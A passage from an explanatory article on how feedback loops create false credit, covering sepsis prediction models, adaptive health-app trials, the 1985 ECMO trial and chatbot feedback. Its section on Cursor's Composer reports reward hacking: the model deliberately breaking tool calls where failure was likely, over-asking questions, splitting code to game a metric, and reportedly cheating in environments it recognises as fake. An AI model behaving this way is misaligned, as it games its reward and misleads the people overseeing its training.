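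The most detailed field data concern a different source of false credit. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It scored each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, using whatever was in the record at the time. Once a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the model could use the order as a sign of sepsis, so a high score after that point reflected what the doctor already suspected.

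Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to three different moments:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
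| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Researchers usually report a figure like the middle row's. But in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or tests for sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. Before those orders, the model did no better than guessing, and flagged patients had sepsis about as often as anyone else. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model less data and fewer chances to give a high score, which could account for part of the drop. The final row is still the more relevant one for a clinician who hasn't yet noticed anything wrong.

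Results from emergency departments are similar. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county hospitals in 2023. The median warning came 0 minutes before sepsis began.

Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting it. So the new model mostly finds patients without relying on clinicians' suspicion. The old version's use of antibiotics as an input may have contributed to its poor results, but Epic also changed the type of model and let each hospital tune it to its own patients, and these changes could also explain the improvement.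 In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

The local tuning could bring the retraining problem back. All four health systems had used the old version to trigger alarms before they switched, and they tuned the new version on past records. If those records date from when the old alarms were in use, they include patients whose care the alarms changed. The study wasn't designed to measure this. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch, so there is no sign that the new alarms kept many cases out of the records.

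The way researchers define sepsis makes it hard to judge how well an alarm predicts it. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alarm prompts clinicians to do both for a patient with failing organs, it can cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case and then get credit for predicting that case. This is another example of selective observation, like police finding crimes only where they patrol.

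### Recording who was treated, and predicting risk without treatment

Hospitals could start by recording which patients got different care because of a model, as Vaid and colleagues recommend. But these records wouldn't show what would have happened without that care. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid also asks government agencies to issue guidelines.

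Using such records to leave treated patients out of retraining can make the risk estimate less accurate. Suppose clinicians in the opening example treat 800 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave the 200 mildest cases untreated. The untreated patients have a 20% risk of death, and the treated ones would have had a 45% risk without treatment, so the average risk without treatment is 40%. If 180 of the treated patients and 40 of the untreated ones die, ignoring the treatment gives an estimate of 22%. Leaving out the treated patients gives 20%, which is further from the correct 40%.

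In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, neither dropping patients nor adding an input that marked them fully restored specificity. In their own simulations, Adam and colleagues found that dropping everyone the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the false records. However, dropping flagged patients also improved AUC when there was no feedback loop, so part of the gain may not have come from repairing the labels.

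A more direct approach is to predict each patient's risk under a stated treatment, including none. The model takes the treatment as an input and learns how it changes the outcome, so a patient's predicted risk without treatment can stay at 40% even if treatment usually lowers it to 20%. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such models but note that they need either randomised trial data or records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If a doctor treats the patients who look sickest and nobody records how they looked, the estimate will be wrong. If the hospital treats every patient above a threshold, the recent records contain no untreated high-risk patients to learn from, and weighting by propensity fails, as it did for the helpdesk that never sent reply B.

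Adding the old model's prediction as an input is not enough either. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tested this on outcomes simulated from breast cancer data. The added input greatly improved accuracy in some cases, but the results for patients depended on the rule for turning predictions into care. When predictions influence outcomes, a rule designed for accuracy can favour whichever prediction is easiest to fulfil.

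### Withholding the model at random

Liley and colleagues suggest a randomised holdout, like the one in Facebook's advertising tests. The hospital doesn't calculate a score for the patients in it, so their outcomes show the risk under typical care without the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs current data of this kind. This argument depends on users reading a risk score as the risk under that care. A score refitted to routine hospital records instead measures the risk after a doctor may have acted on the old score.

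Withholding the alarm puts the patients in the holdout group at risk. If the hospital in the example withheld it from 50 of its 1,000 patients, about 20 of them would die instead of 10. The estimate of 40% would then have a standard error of about seven points, small enough to keep the estimate above the 25% threshold almost every year. Without the holdout, the alternating alarm leads to 200 extra deaths every second year. Real holdouts should cause less harm than in this example, because doctors will notice and treat some of the patients anyway. But the patients put at risk are not the ones who benefit, and a doctor who knows that a warning exists may not want to go without it. Adam and colleagues think that clinics would not accept randomised decisions, because two similar patients could get different predictions.

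The objection is weaker when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses the example of follow-up phone calls to prevent readmission. Pausing the programme to collect clean data would leave its staff without work, whereas a randomised trial can keep the number of calls the same. If a team can call only half of the patients who qualify, choosing them at random takes nothing away from the patients as a group.

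Such trials are expensive, yet models are usually tested on only the untreated half of the patients. Adding the treated patients can favor the worse model, because a model is penalized for each patient whom it flagged and the treatment saved. Chen and colleagues therefore use the untreated group to estimate each patient's risk without treatment and the treatment's likely effect, and reweight the treated patients to match. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method chose the better model more often than using the untreated group alone.

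Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree but warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. These trials are still rare. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, many studies only compare outcomes before and after a model's introduction, so they can't separate its effect from other changes in care.

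*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't require withholding anything from patients. It compares patients just above the alarm threshold with patients just below it, who are almost equally ill but don't trigger the alarm. The study adapts this method, called regression discontinuity, to models that keep changing, and tests it in simulations of heart disease prevention. The comparison measures the effect of treatment near the threshold but provides little information about patients far above it, such as those with a 40% risk in the example.

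### Monitoring charts that allow for intervention

A hospital also needs to notice when a model has become unreliable. Feng and colleagues adapted the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart from factory quality control for this purpose. The chart adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the total exceeds what chance would explain. Their version uses only patients who received standard care, because the extra treatment didn't affect their outcomes.

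Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so the model's overall error rate on them would be misleading. The chart instead compares untreated patients with the same predicted risk, showing, for example, whether those with a 30% score still have the outcome 30% of the time. This works if, among patients with the same score, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would do without it. It also works if hidden reasons for treatment distort the comparison by the same amount over time, because the chart is used to detect changes.

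Feng and colleagues found in simulations that the monitoring chart was slower to detect a failing model when clinicians placed a lot of trust in the model. Those clinicians treated nearly everyone with a high score, which left few untreated patients to check. A method based on inverse propensity weights never detected the failure at the highest level of trust, even though it was given the true propensities.

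They also applied the chart to 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, about a year after monitoring began. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. Both were good reasons to expect the model to fail. A version that the team kept retraining triggered no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still poor. The team assumed that treatment choices met the condition above, which can't be confirmed from the records.

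### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. The second group included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024.

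The wording clearly covers a system that updates itself after each patient, but less clearly covers one that engineers retrain once a year, although the loop is the same. It also refers to biased outputs, but in the opening example the first prediction of 40% was correct, and the trouble began because clinicians acted on it successfully.

In the United States, a manufacturer first seeking approval for a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, those updates don't need a new approval. Liley and colleagues called a similar, earlier FDA proposal "potentially seriously flawed" because it allowed updating without dealing with the effects of treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly criticize the agency's principles for the current plans, which seem to focus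 on monitoring predictive performance. They would prefer regulators to also consider monitoring changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

Under a plan to test each update only against the latest records, the year 2 model in the opening example would pass, because it predicts a 20% risk and 20% of these patients died the year before.

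## Health apps that learn which message works for whom

A health app can safely randomise its messages because missing one reminder to walk does little harm, whereas hospitals hesitate to withhold a risk model's alarms at random. Randomisation removes confounding, so chance becomes the main source of false credit. The app may send each person only a few dozen messages, and people's walking or toothbrushing varies greatly from day to day whatever the app does.

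### The HeartSteps activity app

The HeartSteps app encourages people with mildly high blood pressure to walk more. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a trial in which 91 people used the app and wore a fitness tracker. Five times a day, at hours that suited each user, the app sent either an activity suggestion or nothing. The outcome was the logarithm of the user's step count in the next 30 minutes.

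For the first week, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability of 25%. Then a learning algorithm took over, a variant of Thompson sampling with a separate copy for each user. Every night it re-estimated how much a suggestion adds to that user's steps. The estimate depended on how many messages the user had recently received, how much they used the app, whether they were at home or work, and whether their step count at that time of day had been more variable than usual. The algorithm turned the estimate into a forecast:

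$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\hat m - \eta}{s}$$

Here $\hat m$ is the estimated gain from a suggestion in the user's current situation, $\eta$ is an allowance for the later harm of sending too many suggestions, and $s$ is the estimate's uncertainty. When the forecast was zero or less, the app sent a suggestion with 20% probability. The probability rose with the forecast, up to 80% for forecasts of about 1.15 or more.

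Some of the resulting charts show patterns that strongly suggest learning but could have arisen by chance. One user's forecasts stayed above zero from the first few days to the end. Another's were mostly positive when recent step counts had been steady and mostly negative when they had varied. Successive forecasts come from nearly the same data. After 60 days the algorithm has up to 300 decisions to learn from, and the next day adds five. The first week contains only about nine suggestions. If two or three happen to arrive just before walks the user would have taken anyway, the forecast starts high and can stay high for weeks.

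### Rerunning the trial without the effect

Ghosh and colleagues' test has four steps:

1. Give each user a score, the share of days on which the average forecast was above zero. A score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counts as apparent personalisation.
2. Fit a model of each user's steps to the log, then set the effect of suggestions to zero. Keep everything else, including the ups and downs that the model can't explain.
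3. Run the learning algorithm from the beginning on this altered record, with new random draws deciding when to send suggestions, and compute the score again.
4. Do this 500 times for every user, and compare the number of apparently personalised users in each rerun with the number in the real trial.

In the reruns, people take nearly the same walks each time, while suggestions that have no effect arrive at different times. Any personalisation that appears is therefore spurious.

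The team also tested whether the algorithm had learned to treat a user differently in different situations. They scored how often the forecast was higher with a given feature than without it and, in the reruns, removed only that feature's influence. Each comparison excluded users without enough usable days.

| Apparent pattern | Users in the real trial | Reruns with at least as many |
|---|---|---|
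| Suggestions almost always or almost never seem to help | 18 of 63 | about 20% |
| Suggestions almost always seem to help | 17 of 63 | none |
| Suggestions almost never seem to help | 1 of 63 | all |
| Benefit seems to depend on how variable recent steps were | 39 of 60 | none |
| Benefit seems to depend on location | 7 of 12 | none |
| Benefit seems to depend on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | nearly all |

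The next two rows are evidence that the 18 users were not just a product of chance, even though the total in the top row is consistent with chance. In the reruns, many of the apparently personalised users were people for whom suggestions seemed useless, while in the real trial 17 of the 18 were people for whom they seemed to help. The allowance $\eta$ is a likely reason for the difference, because subtracting it pushes forecasts below zero when suggestions do nothing. Ghosh and colleagues split the count only as a follow-up, which would normally call for caution, but none of the 500 reruns came close to 17.

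For each user, the test compares the real score with the scores from that person's 500 reruns, in which suggestions have no effect. The user whose forecasts stayed positive had a score of 1, which none of that user's reruns produced. Of the 18 apparently personalised users, 13 had scores that were similarly rare in their reruns, and the other five users' scores could easily be due to chance. Even if suggestions had helped nobody, about three of the 63 users would have had scores in the rarest 5% of their reruns, so a few of the 13 may also be false alarms.

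The test gives stronger evidence that the suggestions worked than that the app learned for whom they worked. The first set of reruns removes the effect for everyone, so a suggestion that helped all users equally would also have produced many scores near 1. The results for step variability and location are more informative because they show that the algorithm distinguished between situations. The result for app use is also valuable because the designers expected that feature to matter and now have a reason to redefine it.

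The reruns also assume that the model of people's steps is correct and that people respond to suggestions the same way for 90 days. A user who tires of the messages after a month would violate the second assumption.

### Why averages from adaptive data run low

A learner that sends more of what seems to work also distorts its own records, even without a confounder. For example, suppose a system tries an option with a true success rate of 50%, drops it permanently if the first try fails, and otherwise keeps using it forever. Half of such systems record a success rate of 0%, and the other half end up near 50%, so the recorded rate averages 25%. An agent that abandons a method after one failed run makes the same mistake.

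Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average recorded result of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true average if two conditions hold. First, a better record must never make the system less likely to choose an option, other things being equal. Second, when the system doesn't choose an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. The recorded average equals the true average in expectation only if the option's own results never affect how often the system tries it. Thompson sampling and most other common bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

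The bias arises because the system tries an option more often after a lucky start and avoids it after an unlucky one. New results bring an inflated average back down toward the true value, but a low average stays because the system collects few new results to correct it.

A system that favors whichever option is ahead can record success rates that are too low on average for every option, yet still make the apparent winner look better than it is. In an example from Nie and colleagues, a system tries two options once each and gives a third try to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tie. If both have a true success rate of 50%, each option's recorded rate averages 43.75%. But the recorded rate of the option ahead at the end averages 68.75%, so an operator who looks only at the leader will overrate it.

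Inverse propensity weighting fails in the first example because the system never tries a failed option again. If it tried a failed option 10% of the time, each later try would count ten times, and the average would return to 50%. HeartSteps always kept the probability of a suggestion between 20% and 80%, so no decision needs a weight above 5.

Two other corrections require planning before data collection. In one, the operator takes two results each time, using one to decide what to try next and the other only to estimate the success rate. The second set gives an unbiased estimate but contains only half the data. The other correction, the conditional likelihood method, calculates how probable the results are given the choices the system made. It requires an exact description of the selection rule, and Nie and colleagues add random noise to the rule to make the calculation practical.

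The simulations comparing the methods had five options whose true averages ranged from 0.25 to 1. After 40 tries by a system that explored 10% of the time, the recorded averages were about 0.27 too low, an error slightly larger than the gap between the two best options.

| Correction | Remaining bias | Mean squared error, compared with raw averages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for estimating | none in theory | 135% |
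| Inverse propensity weighting | none in theory | 290% |
| Conditional likelihood | 9% of the original | 62% |

So two of the methods removed the bias but made the typical estimate worse, because they added more random error than the bias they removed. The conditional method's advantage may be smaller in practice, where the selection rule is often more complicated. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) extends the same idea to analysts who also use the adaptive data to decide what to test, for instance by picking the option that looks best.

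### The newborn trial of 1985

Doctors faced this problem long before health apps. In 1985 Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood, on newborns with failing lungs. The team wanted as few babies as possible to get the worse treatment, so they assigned treatments using a rule called randomised play-the-winner.

The rule works like the urn in the policing example. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a random draw decides which treatment the next baby gets. The drawn ball then goes back with a new one, which is for the same treatment if the baby survives and for the other treatment if the baby dies.

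The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and the remaining ten babies all got ECMO and lived. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, a review, reports that the study drew heavy criticism.

The comparison group was a single baby. In a later trial in Boston, six of ten babies survived on conventional treatment, and at that rate a baby has a 40% chance of dying. If the baby in the comparison group had lived, the urn would have held two balls of each kind, and the third baby would have had an even chance of getting either treatment.

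A changing mix of patients can add to the error. Suppose that ECMO makes no difference, and that a trial first admits 100 very ill babies, 40% of whom survive, and later 100 healthier ones, 80% of whom survive. Early luck leads the trial to raise ECMO's share from 50% to 90% between the two groups:

| | ECMO survivors | Conventional survivors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 babies | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
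| Next 100 babies | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All | 92 of 140 (66%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |

ECMO appears to save 19 more babies in every hundred because most of its patients came later. Time is a confounder here, even though the trial assigned every baby at random. Comparing babies within each period removes the error. So does weighting each survivor according to the probability of their treatment, which gives a survival rate of 60% for both treatments. Neither method could have corrected the Michigan trial, because every baby after the second received ECMO.

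The Boston trial, published in 1989, was larger but also adaptive. It assigned babies at random until four had died on one of the treatments. By then, all nine babies on ECMO and six of the ten on conventional treatment had survived. The next 20 all got ECMO, and 19 lived. The combined ECMO figure of 28 survivors out of 29 therefore includes 20 babies with no comparison group from the same period. According to *Pediatric ECMO Research*, both trials caused controversy over how they randomised patients and obtained consent.

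A British trial in the 1990s settled the question. It assigned 185 babies in roughly equal numbers to conventional care or referral to one of five ECMO centres, regardless of earlier patients' outcomes. Of the babies referred for ECMO, 63 of 93 survived, compared with 38 of 92 assigned to conventional care. A Cochrane review of four trials put survival at 77% with ECMO and 44% without it. The Michigan team had credited the right treatment, but based on only one death in the comparison group.

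### The Oralytics toothbrush app

Oralytics encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush better. Participants use an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day the app either sends a prompt or doesn't. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which enrolled 79 patients of Los Angeles dental clinics between September 2023 and July 2024. Each took part for 70 days, which allowed only 140 decisions per person.

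The team had little evidence to start from. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* explains that their design data came from an earlier study, which tracked how 32 people brushed their teeth for 28 days without sending them messages. The data therefore couldn't show how people respond to prompts. A ten-person pilot came next, in spring 2023.

Unlike HeartSteps, Oralytics used one model for everyone and updated it each Sunday with all participants' data. In simulations based on the finished trial, this pooling raised the average brushing score from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds compared with a separate model for each person, a tiny gain but larger than chance would explain. Pooling also complicates the analysis, because one person's lucky week can change the prompts that everyone else gets. Standard methods treat participants as independent, so these methods are generally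 invalid for such data, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), which calls finding broadly usable replacements an open challenge.

The designers also made the probability of sending a prompt vary smoothly with the estimated benefit. With an abrupt rule, a slight difference in the early data could cause two otherwise identical trials to diverge. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found in simulations that a smooth rule earned about as much reward as an abrupt one and made the findings easier to replicate.

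After the trial, Trella and colleagues applied the resampling test to 16 situations, using the 72 participants whose data had been saved correctly. For each situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from prompts there. They highlight three results:

| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Verdict of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor recent brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Probably real |
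| Morning, nearly ideal recent brushing, more recent prompts, app opened the day before | Prompts don't help | Probably real |
| Morning, poor recent brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Probably chance |

In the last situation, the estimated benefit rose during the trial, much as it did in the persuasive HeartSteps charts. The two positive verdicts are weaker than they look, because the team judged them by comparing charts and picked them from 16 situations. A single model with five coefficients also produced all 16 estimates, so they aren't separate findings. The 2024 paper does not include the trial's planned main analysis, which was meant to test whether prompts improved brushing overall.

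### Faults and late prompts

Technical faults can also create false credit if the log records a prompt that never reached the participant. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team watched for such faults. Staff checked for two problems in the most serious category, sending far too many or too few prompts and using probabilities outside the permitted range, and never found either.

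Lesser faults did occur. The algorithm went down twice, affecting 23 people in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024. The app then followed a backup schedule already prepared for each participant's remaining days. If the system could not build a new schedule, it chose each prompt with 50% probability, and if some data were malformed, it stored them but did not learn from them. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm had chosen the prompts correctly, but another program had sent some phones blank schedules. The team fixed this the next business day and recorded which participants and decisions it had affected, so that later analyses could allow for it.

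After the trial, researchers found a larger problem with the timing of the prompts. The app had scheduled them by the brushing hours that participants gave at the start. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and a brushing session. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived, so the prompt can't have caused that session. Because the app chose prompts at random, such cases shouldn't create a false benefit on average, but they make any real benefit look smaller and harder to distinguish from chance.

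In a follow-up trial, the app therefore learns when to send prompts. It sends them with a fixed 50% probability in each half of the day, and uses each person's past brushing to predict the next session. It schedules the prompt before the predicted time, and earlier if the prediction is uncertain. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists 230 planned participants and a completion date of September 2027. Only one of the two groups gets the coaching, so the trial can show whether the app as a whole improves brushing.

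So far, Gullapalli and colleagues have reported on the timing for the first 20 people to finish. Of the half-days with brushing, 58.8% had a session within three hours after the scheduled time, compared with 48.8% for the times the same people had reported themselves. This comparison could favour the new method, because a prompt that leads someone to brush soon afterwards makes its own timing look accurate, and the self-reported times had no prompts. The earlier trial timed its prompts by the self-reported times, so this effect would have favoured those times, but the new method still scored 52.4% against 42.5% on those data. The follow-up trial allows a cleaner check, because about half of its scheduled times have no prompt.

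## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on users' reactions

Health apps can measure walking or toothbrushing with a sensor, but developers of chatbots and coding assistants usually have to judge an answer by the user's reaction, such as keeping the code, complaining or clicking a thumbs-up. Many answers get no clear reaction, and the answer itself can affect whether it gets one, so selective observation is a common source of false credit in these systems.

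### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on live use. Composer works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits the user's program. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the training cycle as it worked in early 2026:

1. Cursor gives users the current version and records how they respond to it.
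2. Software converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. The new version takes a series of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

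One training cycle at Cursor takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the model being trained. YouTube's engineers needed importance weights because older systems had produced their logs, but Cursor largely avoids that problem by retraining so often. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions to make progress.

Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, where the software can copy a computer quite faithfully but has to guess how a person would react. Live training removes the guess. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people using Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model:

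| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or the number of users. Faster answers could also explain some of the drop in complaints.

### Attempts that disappeared from the record

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it.

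Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success on a certain task. A real attempt earns $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (-1) = -0.4$ on average, while an attempt discarded because of a broken call earns 0. With a success probability of $p$, a real attempt earns $2p - 1$ on average, so Composer gets a higher average reward by breaking the call whenever $p$ is below 50%.

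Broken calls can spread even if training never rewards them. The probabilities of everything the model might write next add up to one, so making a real attempt less likely makes something else more likely. Broken calls were an alternative that training never made less likely.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is better at any chance of success above zero. The following table adds some invented numbers, with 500 easy tasks that succeed 90% of the time and 500 hard ones that succeed 30% of the time:

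| Hard tasks | Broken calls in the data | Tasks solved | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer tries them | none | 600 | +0.2 |
| Composer breaks the call | discarded | 450 | +0.8 |
| Composer breaks the call | counted as −1 | 450 | −0.1 |

In the middle row, the recorded reward quadruples while users get a quarter fewer solved tasks.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

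Giving every question −1 would penalize useful questions too. If the user's answer raises the chance of a good edit from 30% to 80%, the expected reward rises from −0.4 to +0.6, minus a penalty for interrupting the user. If the chance stays at 30%, the question didn't help. A fair reward for a question would therefore have to depend on the final edit in the conversation. Cursor expects feedback to become more like this as agents take on longer tasks and users judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

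Unnecessary questions can also distort the first measure in the A/B test. Suppose users make 60 safe requests, where they would keep 90% of the edits, and 40 risky ones, where they would keep 40%. If Composer edits every time, users keep 70 of 100 edits. If it asks a question instead of editing when a request is risky, they keep 54 of 60. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 90%, but users lose 16 useful edits. The gain of 2.28% would be more convincing if it were reported with the number of edits each version made.

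The two failures differ in how much the reward's design contributed to them. The broken calls are a clear case of selective observation, because recording every failed attempt was enough to remove their advantage. The problem with the questions lies partly in the reward's design, because even a complete record of edits would not settle how many points a question deserves. Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to do well on a measure of complexity. The splitting does improve the measure, so that problem comes entirely from a bad reward.

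### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want working code and are "less forgiving", so each trick effectively becomes a bug report.

Federico Cassano, the research lead for the later Composer 2, gives some support for this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says that a model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get a better reward. Training on real use doesn't offer that opportunity. But his observation also casts some doubt on the tests before each release, since a model that behaves differently in artificial settings could pass them and still cheat in live use.

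Cursor's examples are weak evidence for the claim. Users who got broken tool calls may have been annoyed, but the system discarded exactly those cases. Engineers caught the problem with clarifying questions by watching the editing rate. Users' displeasure can correct a model only if it affects the reward or if someone looking for it notices it. Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model *if* the reward captures what users want, which it didn't in either example. To test the claim, Cursor would have to compare how often tricks appear, and how long they last, in live and simulated training, but it has not published such a comparison.

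Code is also a favourable case because a program that doesn't work often fails visibly, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may be pleased with it.

### The few users who rate an answer

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people rarely use them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the usual feedback rate at 0.5% to 5% of interactions, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond.

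Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions, 625 of them well. If 4% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the operator sees 25 thumbs up and 75 thumbs down. The chatbot appears to succeed 25% of the time, but its actual success rate is 62.5%.

This error doesn't necessarily give false credit to any particular kind of answer. If two versions of the chatbot have the same response rates, the better one will still tend to get better ratings. The comparison becomes misleading when an answer changes who responds, as with the helpdesk reply whose friendly invitation drew more survey responses from satisfied customers. If a polite tone discourages complaints, a system trained on ratings will learn to use that tone when it fails.

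Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, try to correct the overall share of positive ratings for differences in how often people rate each topic. Software sorts users' requests into topics, estimates the share of positive ratings in each, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. If people rate answers about coding ten times as often as answers about cooking, for instance, the extra ratings no longer give coding more weight in the average.

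They tested this on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, treating a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good. They then hid most of the scores to simulate sparse feedback. Response rates varied by topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones:

| Method | Estimated share of good answers (truth: 62%) |
|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26% |
| Inverse propensity weighting by topic | 38% |
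| Grouping by topic | 36% |
| Grouping, with the same two response rates estimated for all topics | 85% |
| Grouping, with assumptions about response rates | 55% |

Grouping alone leaves an error of 26 percentage points. It can correct for topics that attract more ratings, but it is accurate only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond. Someone whose password reset fails is probably more likely to leave a rating than someone whose reset works, and both belong to the same topic.

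More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. For each topic, the operator knows how many people responded and how many of them were satisfied, but these two numbers can't determine three unknowns, the true quality and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. In the example with 25 thumbs up and 75 thumbs down, the chatbot could also have answered only 250 questions well, with 10% of each group responding. The search logs had the same kind of problem, since clicks alone couldn't separate relevance from position.

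The method in the last row of the table uses outside information to get within 8 points of the true value. It assumes that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones about 2.5 times as often, with some leeway for each topic. As Morandi and Viswanathan varied the largest possible difference in response rates from none to thirtyfold, this method's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the error of the raw ratings grew from 2.5 points to 43. The correction therefore increased the error when response rates did not differ. In 50 repetitions of the main test, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically about 40 points wide.

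These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulation drew satisfied users' basic response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, so they averaged exactly the 7% that the method assumed. Real operators don't know this rate. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating it by doubling the share of conversations that get a thumbs-up, but that amounts to assuming that half of all answers are good. In the example, 2.5% of conversations got a thumbs-up, so the rule gives a response rate of 5%. The 25 thumbs up then imply 500 good answers out of 1,000, however many were actually good. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the leeway in their assumptions is wide enough to allow for a wrong estimate, but their main experiments used the fixed 7%, so they didn't test this rule.

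A more direct check is to have people grade a random sample of conversations. With 400 conversations, the estimate in the example would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking their method this way, although graders and users may disagree about what a good answer is.

They also cite a real deployment in which ratings suggested a quality of 34%, while the corrected figure was 83%. Both figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which puts an invention on the public record so that nobody else can patent it. The 83% appears to be the correction's own estimate, so the example shows how much the correction can change a figure, but not that the new figure is right. The later paper notes that the 2025 document contained no public, reproducible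 validation, and leaves a test on a real deployment with known quality to future work.

### Feedback in what users type next

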